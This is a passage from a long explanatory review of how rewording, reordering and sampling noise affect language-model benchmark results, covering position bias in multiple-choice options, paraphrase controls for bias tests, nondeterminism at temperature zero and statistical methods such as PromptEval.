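Rewording the question itself probably affects models' results more than changing the template does. New templates changed whether GPT-4.1-mini was correct on 12% of the SimpleQA questions, while Faghih and colleagues' rewordings changed GPT-4.1's result on 30%. However, their figure also counts switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

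Poor scoring thus explains most of the large swings in average accuracy on the multiple-choice tests, but not the changes in individual answers.

### The wording of the answer options

Log-likelihood scoring is also sensitive to how the benchmark's author phrased the options. It compares the probabilities of exact strings, so a model that has learned a fact may still assign the official answer a low probability because that wording was rare in its training data. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Portuguese word for a bus. A model trained mostly on Brazilian text will assign a higher probability to the Brazilian word than to the European one, so its score will depend on which word the author chose.

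To measure the effect, they trained pairs of models from scratch on the same documents, one on the English originals and one on a Spanish translation, so both should have learned the same facts. Each model was tested in its own language. On MMLU, the English model scored 2.7 points higher at 1 billion parameters, 3.8 at 3 billion and 3.4 at 8 billion. When the smallest models had to write out their answers to easy science questions, the gap disappeared (33.1% against 33.2%).

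To remove the difference in language, Janeiro and colleagues trained another model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back. Compared with a model trained on the original English, it scored 2.3 points lower on the easy science questions and 4.4 points lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. The back-translation may have lost a little content, but the training sets differed mostly in wording.

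Their remedy, ParaEval, has a model write up to five alternative phrasings of every option. The tester then scores each option by its most probable version:

chosen option = the i with the largest value of max over j of log P(aᵢⱼ | question)

Here aᵢⱼ is the j-th phrasing of option i. On MMLU this reduced the gap between the English and Spanish models to about half a point at every size. It nearly eliminated the gap between the two English models on the science questions. On HellaSwag it overcorrected, leaving the back-translated model 1.3 points ahead.

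Janeiro and colleagues also claim that a substantial fraction of errors are mismatches of phrasing, in which the model has the knowledge, though their data support this less well. When they reworded only the correct answer and kept its most probable version, accuracy on science questions rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the larger ones. But the correct answer had up to six chances to get a high score and each wrong option had only one, so accuracy would have risen even if the phrasings differed purely by luck. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. When every option had the same number of chances, the smallest English model gained 0.9 points on MMLU and lost 1.7 on the easy science questions. ParaEval is therefore more convincing as a way to compare models fairly than as proof that they know much more than their scores indicate.

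### How much changes by chance

A model that samples its tokens will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it gets a question right 70% of the time regardless of the wording, and a tester runs each wording five times. Chance alone then gives the share of right answers for each wording a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 0.2.

Chance variation can easily look like a strong effect of wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time regardless of wording, and a tester runs each of ten wordings five times. There is a 69% chance that at least one wording scores five out of five while at least one other scores two or fewer, a spread of 60 percentage points or more. With a single run per wording, correctness would differ between any two wordings 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

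Averaging over many questions reduces the problem. With 1,000 such questions and one run of each, the standard deviation of the overall score is about 1.4 points. Chance therefore has little effect on the average over a large benchmark, but it remains a serious problem for claims about a single item.

Repeated runs let the tester estimate the chance part and subtract it. With R runs per wording, the variance between the wordings' observed scores is approximately

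observed variance = real variance between wordings + p(1 − p) / R

In the example, a tester might find that the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, so their variance is 0.0625. Chance accounts for 0.21 / 5 = 0.042 of this. The remaining 0.0205 corresponds to a real standard deviation of about 0.14. A tester with one run per wording, as in *Brittlebench*, can't make this correction.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) shows that the relative effects of the prompt and repeated sampling depend heavily on what the tester measures. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, and repeated sampling accounted for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. A tester who measured fluency and ran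 each prompt only once could have mistaken mostly random variation for an effect of the prompt.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens but does not guarantee identical output. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can change the final result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) with identifying this as a frequent cause of differing output. The server's calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins.

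The differences are tiny, and they matter only when the two most probable tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then picks the other token, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature zero in five kinds of batch. The output in a batch of eight diverged from the original at the 58th token, and the other three comparisons matched exactly. This shows that divergence is possible, but a test of one prompt can't show how common it is.

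Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, does not guarantee identical output either, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Engineers can rewrite the software so that the output no longer depends on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did so and obtained identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this change reduces the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Most testers use commercial services and can't make that change, so they need repeated runs even at temperature zero.

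### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Many researchers edit prompts to study something other than wording. For example, to test whether a model's medical advice depends on the patient's gender, they replace "he" with "she" and count how often the advice changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this count alone isn't enough to tell whether gender affects the advice.

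Their reason is that every such edit is a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics for an intervention that bundles several causes. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens in the prompt and how common their combinations are. A tester could also change the gender in many other ways, such as adding a line that states it, and a model may respond differently to each. "The effect of gender" is well defined only if all these versions have the same effect, and the instability of language models is a good reason to think they don't.

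The solution is a control condition that changes the text without changing the patient. Yang and colleagues first calculate the share of tokens that the gender edit changed in each prompt. They then have a language model paraphrase the original prompt while changing a similar share, aiming for a difference of no more than half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts meets this target, they use the closest one that changes less text than the gender edit, so that the control is not unfairly disruptive.

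Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a gender edit with a paraphrase of a different size can therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of changing the gender.

They then test whether the targeted edit changes the output more than the paraphrase of the same prompt does. For prompt i, the quantity of interest is

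Δᵢ = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

where d measures the distance between the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. (They mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and larger the more they differ.) A paired t-test divides the average of the Δᵢ by its standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the Δᵢ and N is the number of prompts. A large positive result means that the targeted edit has an effect beyond rewording. Pairing removes the differences between prompts that are easy to disturb and prompts that are not.

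This measure detects a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, which does not affect the flip rate because the answer is still "yes". For flip rates, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They resample the original prompts 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and check how often the targeted edit causes no more flips than the paraphrase.

In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 questions from MedQA, a medical examination benchmark. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrasing result, the gender result would look like evidence of considerable gender bias. However, the paraphrase rewrote one sentence per question, which may have changed more text than the gender swap did. A gender effect on a few percent of the questions also remains possible, because the 95% interval for the difference runs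 from about −2 to +4 percentage points if the two rates are treated as independent samples.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined MedPerturb, a set of edited clinical cases. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), who created it, had concluded that changes in gender and style affect models more than they affect clinicians. The repeat analysis used 100 patient cases and two Llama models. For each case, the model answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit and needed resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added expressions of uncertainty or colourful language.

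Four edits, three questions, two models and five statistical measures gave 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase after correction for the number of tests. All 5 concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

Repeated sampling alone would not have been a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to each unchanged prompt and compared the effects of the edits with that variation. The effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, however, it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline, so the models reacted about as much to ordinary rewording as to the edits.

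To check that their test could detect changed answers, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers to this question, as it should.

The method also detected a real gender bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to identify each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which reduces the odds by roughly 40%. The flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 points, because the model was usually so confident that the shift did not change its answer. Yang and colleagues found the bias by estimating the direction of the change. A flip rate can hide a consistent shift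 in one direction because it counts changes towards "professor" and towards "nurse" alike.

The MedPerturb result is weaker evidence of fairness than it may appear. With 100 cases and flip rates near 10%, the usual formula for independent samples implies that a gender edit would need to cause about 11 more flips than the paraphrase to reach statistical significance. The tests based on probabilities can detect smaller effects, but Yang and colleagues warn against reading a null result as the absence of an effect. They also note that some paraphrases may have altered the medical meaning, which would enlarge the baseline and hide real effects. Anyone using a commercial model without access to its probabilities must rely on the less sensitive measures.

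### Testing many wordings at lower cost

Controls and repeated runs multiply the number of answers a tester needs. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so trying 100 templates takes about 1.4 million answers per model, without repeats. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which runs a small share of the template-question combinations and estimates the results for the rest.

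It uses a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who answered different sets of questions. In the simplest version, each template i has a number θᵢ for how well the language model does with it, and each item j has a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The probability is 50% if θᵢ equals βⱼ and 73% if θᵢ is one unit higher. The tester first runs a random selection of combinations, balanced so that every template and every item appears about equally often. Fitting the formula to those results gives estimates of all the θᵢ and βⱼ. A template's score is its average over all items, using the actual result where there is one and the predicted probability elsewhere.

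With this method, Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores over 100 MMLU templates using about as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full, or 2% of the total. Estimates near the middle of the distribution were accurate with few answers, but the extremes needed more, including the low end, which matters most to ordinary users. Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the score that 95% of templates exceed as a guide to what someone unskilled at writing prompts would get.

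They also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Averaged over the 57 subjects in MMLU, scores differed little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct always came first. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Some of that gap must be chance, because a subject has around 250 questions on average and the gap is between the extremes of 100 templates.

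PromptEval can't replace a full test of stability, because its formula assumes that a template makes every item easier or every item harder. It can't represent a template that corrects one answer and spoils another. A tester who wants flip rates still has to run every wording on at least a subset of the items.

### Official guidance

Government bodies began to publish advice on these statistical questions in 2026. In January the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST called the practices preliminary and invited comments until the end of March.

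In a February NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is less certain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions with one run each. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points for all similar questions. If a quarter of that variance comes from differences between runs on the same question, the interval for the benchmark's own questions is about ±1.2 points.

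A tester who has tried ten wordings of a question can say fairly precisely how a model behaves on those ten, but less certainly how it behaves across all the ways users might phrase the question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of random error, each of which shrinks as the tester adds more of that kind. More runs will not reduce the uncertainty from having tried only a few wordings. Adding items, wordings or runs will not correct a poor scoring method either, so the tester has to try another method and report how much the result changes.

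Like the brittleness score, NIST's analysis separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models had nearly equal average scores, about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each question in word problems about small tables, but less consistent when judging whether arguments are logically valid.

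### A test design

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's advice depends on how patients write. It has 200 patient messages, each with advice that its doctors consider correct. The hospital could test the model as follows, using the controls above.

1. Choose changes that patients really make, such as spelling mistakes, informal phrasing or listing symptoms in another order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for independent testers by a group of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, likewise recommends prompts that resemble actual use. Keep the answer format and the scoring the same for all versions, and define a flip before looking at any results.

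2. Have doctors read the edited messages without seeing the model's answers, and decide whether the advice ought to stay the same. Remove versions that change the medical meaning. If there are too many to read, let a model filter them and have the doctors check a random sample.

3. Run every version several times. Ten wordings of 200 messages with five runs each take 10,000 answers. Run the original wording equally often, which doubles the cost but shows how many changes occur with no edit at all. If the budget is too small, use fewer messages for the item-level tests and estimate the average scores of the other wordings with PromptEval.

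4. If the hospital also wants to test a particular factor, such as the patient's gender, add a paraphrase of each message that changes the same share of the text. Compare the two edits message by message, and check whether the changes go in a consistent direction.

5. Grade the answers by meaning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This matters for judge models too, since they are themselves sensitive to wording. Polo and colleagues found that the ranking of four models changed under 36% of the prompts they gave a judge.

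6. Report the average score, the flip rate and the share of messages that the model answered correctly under every wording. Give each an interval, and calculate it by resampling whole messages with all their versions, because answers to the same message are not independent. If 30 of the 200 messages flip, for example, the flip rate is 15% with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. Put the worst-case result beside the same figure for the unedited prompt. A model that is right 90% of the time on a message, whatever the wording, will still fail at least once in ten runs 65% of the time.

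## Experiments that change only the order of the input

Reordering a prompt is less likely than paraphrasing it to change the question by accident, because every word stays the same. Researchers have reordered the options of multiple-choice items, few-shot examples, the premises of reasoning problems and the documents in long prompts. Most of the evidence concerns options, which are the easiest to reorder.

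### Answer options

The correct answer to a multiple-choice question depends on what the options say, so their order usually should not affect it. But "All of the above" has to come last, and people also find a scale from "very negative" to "very positive" harder to use when it is shuffled.

Four answer options can be arranged in 24 orders, but most testers run fewer. In a rotation, every option moves down one place and the last one moves to the top, so ABCD becomes DABC, then CDAB, then BCDA. Across these four orders, each option appears in each place once. Another design puts the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, and so on, and compares the scores.

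Two studies from 2023 shaped the debate over why reordering multiple-choice options changes a model's answers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, as reported in *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026). They suspected that order matters most when a model is undecided between its top two or three choices. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, attributed most of the effect to a preference for particular option letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) notes that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also found position effects that varied by model and task.

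In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MMLU with every correct answer at the same letter. The models ran without their extended "thinking" mode. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
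| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. This is true when the smallest model is compared with the rest, but the trend among the larger models is weak. Averaged over all prompt styles, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. The gap also varied by language. When GPT-5.2 answered step by step, its gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese.

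These gaps are lower limits on the share of unstable items, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

### Flips and skewed letters

The two most common measures in this research are the flip rate, which is how often the model switches to a different option when the order changes, and the skew, which is how unevenly it spreads its answers over the letters. A model can be high on one and low on the other.

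Ok and colleagues worked out the exact relation between them for balanced orders such as rotations. If a model always picks the same text on an item, that text visits every letter once, so the item adds equally to A, B, C and D. Only items that flip can make the letter counts uneven. Let F be the share of items that flip at least once, K the number of options, and g the share of the answers on those flipping items that fall on a given letter. The letter's share of all answers is then

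(1 − F) × 1/K + F × g

and its distance from an even share is F × (g − 1/K). Taking the standard deviation over the letters gives

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers on flipping items

Two invented models with four options show why the letter counts alone are ambiguous.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Items that flip | 60% | 15% |
| Choice of A, B, C, D on those items | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 45%, 25%, 25%, 5% |
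| Choice of A, B, C, D on all items | 28%, 25%, 25%, 22% | 28%, 25%, 25%, 22% |

Two models can choose each option letter equally often even when reordering the options changes one model's answers four times as often as the other's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled five options at random for each run, and Claude chose the option listed first 22.1% of the time, rather than the 20% expected if order had no effect. With 29,580 answers, that difference is far too large to be chance, but it does not show how many of Claude's decisions depended on the order.

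A model can have similar flip rates in two studies but different position preferences. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed options, on pairs of statements presented in both orders. Jev's choice changed with the order for 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. It favoured the second statement in one of these studies and had almost no overall preference for either position in the other. Repeating 493 requests unchanged produced the same winner in 98.6% of cases, so sampling noise accounts for only a small part of the flips.

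Average accuracy can hide both measures. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026), two random orders led to the same choice on only 58 to 78% of items whose options formed a scale, compared with at least 95.6% of items with unordered categories. Average accuracy changed by less than one point. Shuffling a scale is not strictly a harmless edit, so the low agreement on those items partly results from the experiment's design.

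### Preference for a letter or for a place

A model that chooses D too often may favour either the letter D or whichever option comes last. A question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times in 50 questions, and D was always the last option. Moving the option texts around reveals a preference but can't show which kind it is, because D still comes last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own experiment, which moved the correct answer through all four places.

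One way to tell whether a model is following an option's letter or its position is to print the letters out of order, for example as C, A, D, B. A model that keeps choosing A, now on the second line, is following the letter, while one that keeps choosing the first line, now labelled C, is following the position.

Another way to tell whether a model prefers a position or a label is to replace the labels. If the model prefers the letter "A" itself, the preference should weaken when that letter is removed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) changed the labels on legal questions from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters and then to digits, and the preference for the first position barely changed. It concludes that the bias is mainly about position and only secondarily about the label, whereas Zheng and colleagues put more emphasis on the label. However, the models saw only the options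 and not the question, so they had less content to go on than in an ordinary test.

*ABCD* (2026) uses questions and answers made of random words. No option is better than another, so any consistent preference the model shows must come from the options' labels or positions, the answer format, or the examples in the prompt.

Some models choose between options that have no letter labels. Laya, a small decision model, reads an identical marker before each option and gives each option a score without writing any text. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) quotes a note in the Laya developers' code about a test with five identical options. The scores differed by up to 3.59, which corresponds to odds of about 36 to 1 before the software rescales the scores. Because the options had the same marker and the same content, only their position can explain the gap. Preferences for labels and for positions therefore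 both seem to be real, and the balance between them depends on the model and the task.

### Flips on items the model is guessing

A flip is easiest to interpret when the model answers correctly in one order but not in another. Flips are expected on items the model cannot answer, because two independent random guesses among four options differ 75% of the time.

A model that either knows an answer or guesses blindly should flip between two orders about as often as it is wrong, which gives a benchmark for judging flip rates. Suppose each question has K options, and the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses on the rest. On a guessed item, it flips between any two orders with probability (K − 1)/K and is wrong with the same probability. Its flip rate and error rate are therefore both (1 − k)(K − 1)/K.

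| Model | Error rate | Flip rate between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 27.7% |
| MedGemma | 52.4% | 59.1% |

The Qwen figures come from Khan and colleagues, who used 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Both models changed their answers less often than the calculation predicts, presumably because they sometimes pick the same wrong option wherever it appears. The share of answers that change also depends on how many orders are tested. Across all eight orders in the study, 77% of the smaller model's answers and 55% of the larger model's changed at least once.

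In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They shuffled the options, rotated them by one or two places, or swapped wrong options while leaving the correct one in place. The mean flip rate was 59.1%, and the highest, after a rotation, was 72.9%. On one question, the model correctly chose option B, the anterior ethmoidal artery, but chose B again after the artery had moved to A.

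The MedGemma study concludes that for nearly three-quarters of the questions, the answer depends more on position than on content. But blind guessing would produce a flip rate of 75%, and MedGemma was right only 47.6% of the time in the original order. The mean flip rate of 59.1% is about 7 points higher than it would be if the model answered some questions reliably and guessed blindly on the rest. This suggests that position has some effect, but a much smaller one than the 59.1% implies.

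The paper's other results also cast doubt on the 59.1% figure. Accuracy fell by up to 27.4 percentage points after a rotation, which would leave it near 20%, below chance. Yet average accuracy per order was 45.1% when Sadanandan and Behzadan ran 1,000 of the questions in four orders to take a majority vote. A fault in the scoring, unreadable answers or memorised answer letters could explain a score below chance, but ordinary guessing could not. The 59.1% also describes only one family of medical models.

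Broader evidence supports the link between flips and uncertainty. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Flips also clustered on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. In the typical case, an item that flipped had a smaller gap between those probabilities than an item that did not about 85% of the time. The pattern held even among items that the model got wrong in every order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suspicion looks right, although a correlation does not show that uncertainty causes the flips.

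When a model is guessing and its answer changes with the order of the input, users still have reason not to rely on that answer. The change is weaker evidence of position bias, though, because the underlying problem is the model's lack of knowledge. Keeping the order fixed would only make the guess consistently right or consistently wrong, by luck.

### Rotating the options of decision models

Decision models such as Laya and Jev return a probability for each listed option, and other software may act on the choice without a person reading it. Khan and L tested Laya on 951 questions. For questions with three or five options, they ran every rotation of the options. For questions with twelve, they drew six random orders once and used the same six for every question and model, so that comparisons between models would not depend on which orders were drawn.

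Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of the questions, and on 19.7% of those in English. Its accuracy differed by 10.1 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. When Khan and L divided the questions into thirds by Laya's confidence, it changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

The results by language show the effect of guessing. On 26 Bengali questions with three options, Laya was right 24.4% of the time and flipped on 84.6% of the questions. Three independent guesses among three options fail to agree 89% of the time, so the Bengali flip rate is almost no evidence about the effect of position. A language model wrote the questions and the answer key, and Khan and L kept only questions on which a second pass by that model agreed with the key. Accuracy therefore measures agreement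 with that model, but the flip rate is calculated without the answer key.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models using Latin squares, which are sets of orders in which every option appears once in each position. They report that sensitivity grows with the number of options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy under the worst order for each question when there were 4 options, but 44.2% when there were 151.

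Much of that decline may come from the measure. The worst-case score by item cannot rise as a tester adds versions, and this test uses as many orders as there are options. If the model had a constant 0.55% chance of failing in each order, independently, it would score 97.8% with 4 orders and about 43% with 151. Real failures cluster on particular questions, so the match is only rough, but it shows that the score can drop this way without the model becoming more sensitive to order. Another model, Intern-Decision 4B, fell from 96.8% with 4 options to 7.5% with 60. The same calculation predicts 61%, so that model does seem to cope worse with long lists.

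### Why high scores can hide position bias

A model that is nearly always right can show a preference for an option's position on only a few items. Ok and colleagues note that the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate, because every item that flips across the K rotations must produce at least one wrong answer. With four options and 98% accuracy, at most 8% of items can flip, even if position decides every answer the model is unsure of.

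Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for position bias. He used 24,000 calls to run every order of the options for questions from five MMLU subjects, and registered his predictions before he had seen half of the data. A chi-squared test, which compares how often the model chose each letter with an even split, detected position bias only where a model's base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

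The upper limit follows almost directly from the arithmetic. If the calls were spread evenly, each model answered 50 questions per subject in 24 orders, which makes 1,200 answers and an expected 300 per letter. Suppose the model makes e errors and every one of them lands on A, drawn equally from the other letters. The chi-squared statistic is then

e²/300 + 3 × (e/3)²/300 = e²/225

The test statistic must exceed 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A model that chose A every time it was wrong would reach that threshold only with 42 errors, or 3.5% of its answers, so the test would miss the bias if the model's accuracy were above about 96.5%. Tamba therefore says that the lack of a signal in leading models on MMLU means that the bias can't be measured there, not that it is absent. Harder questions would produce more errors and make the bias easier to detect.

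The lower limit is less general. Tamba attributes it to the task's demands overwhelming any subject-specific pattern. But Qwen3-0.6B, which was right 49.4% of the time in Khan and colleagues' study, clearly favoured some answer positions. About 15% of its answers would have had to change for them to be spread evenly over the letters.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering might reduce order effects, since a model that works out the answer has less need for a shortcut. Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which write long chains of reasoning, as nearly immune to position bias. In their tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased with thinking on.

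*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that a given reasoning model shows more position bias on the questions it reasons about at greater length. The paper covers 13 set-ups, including DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. According to a summary published by NeuronFeed, the correlation between length and bias was positive in 12 of them, ranging from 0.11 to 0.41 after adjusting for accuracy.

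These results are compatible, because a model can have little bias on average and still show most of it on hard questions, which it also reasons about longest. To test whether the extra reasoning causes the bias or only accompanies hard questions, the researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and let the model continue from there. TokenFeed's *The longer AI thinks the more it cheats* reports that one small model, R1-Qwen-7B, switched from the correct answer to one in its preferred position 16% of the time from early points and 32% from late ones. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, but only long chains of reasoning have late points, so hard questions are probably over-represented among them.

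Reasoning may help least when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small open models choose between economic options. Asking them to explain their reasoning first raised the estimated position bias from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and reversed its direction for Qwen 3 8B (from 0.31 to −1.14). It also generally made choices more deterministic, which could turn a slight tendency into a consistent one.

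### Few-shot examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that reordering the same few-shot examples, which should not change the task they teach, could move a model's accuracy from close to the best published results to no better than chance. An order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another.

Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so testers use a sample or choose orders with a clear pattern. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) takes the latter approach for a task that rates sentiment on a five-point scale, using 25 examples, five for each rating. It arranges them from the lowest rating to the highest, from the highest to the lowest, or in a fixed random order. If a model favours the most recent examples, its ratings should be higher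 with the first order and lower with the second. Separate tests change where the examples appear relative to the question and which number stands for which rating.

Experiments on order need to keep the set of examples fixed, because the answers in the examples can make a model prefer certain letters whatever order the examples are in. When Li and colleagues added five standard examples, the gap between letters grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They suggest this happened because some letters were correct more often than others in the examples. *ABCD* found a similar effect even with meaningless questions.

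Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that three examples increased MedGemma's letter skew from 0.137 to 0.472 and lowered its accuracy to 35.7%. The second skew value cannot be right, because under their formula it would mean that the model's letters and the correct ones overlapped too little for accuracy to exceed 6%. The skew may still have increased, but not by the published amount.

### Premises in a reasoning problem

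The order of a set of premises does not affect which conclusions follow from them. In any of their six possible orders, the premises "If Ann comes, Bob comes", "If Bob comes, Carl stays away" and "Ann comes" imply that Carl stays away. Researchers shuffle the premises, keep the question last and compare the model's accuracy across the orders.

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) changed only the order of the premises in reasoning problems. Models did best when the premises came in the order in which a proof would use them, and other orders could lower performance by more than 30%. Rearranging the sentences of school mathematics problems from GSM8K also lowered accuracy.

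Reordering ordinary word problems takes more care than reordering formal logic. "She then spends half of what is left" depends on the sentence before it, so moving it changes the calculation or leaves "she" without a referent. Even a valid rearrangement can make a problem harder, because the reader has to remember a premise until it becomes useful. A fall in accuracy shows that the model is sensitive to order, but people might share some of that sensitivity, and we would have to test them on the same orders to find out how much.

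### Documents in a long prompt

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the question. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in the Middle* that when exactly one document contained the answer, models did worse if it was in the middle than if it was near the beginning or the end, even though its position should not matter.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on eight current models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. Each question came with 20 documents, with the relevant one in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. For six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 to 2.8 points.

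Gaps that small could easily be due to chance. If 10% of the 500 answers changed at random between right and wrong from one placement to another, the largest gap among five placements would average about 2.3 points. The original effect has therefore nearly disappeared for these models in English at this length. The Arabic results are less reassuring, since three of the larger models have gaps of more than 5 points.

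Twenty documents fill only a small part of a modern context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) measured input length as a share of that maximum. As the window filled, the advantage of early material shrank while that of late material stayed the same. When the window is nearly full, a model may therefore use a fact at the start little better than one in the middle.

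The same study measured finding a fact separately from reasoning with it. Reasoning accuracy was about 10 points lower than retrieval accuracy and varied with position in much the same way. When a model had retrieved the facts correctly, its reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B it was nearly the same at every position. This pattern suggests that position mostly affects whether a model finds the material and has less effect on how well it uses it, although questions with successful retrieval may also be easier in other ways.

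## Experiments that add irrelevant text

A prompt can contain every fact a model needs and also irrelevant text, such as search results on the wrong subject or earlier messages from a chat. To measure the effect of irrelevant text, called a distractor, researchers add it to a prompt without changing the question or the needed facts. They then compare the model's scores with and without it.

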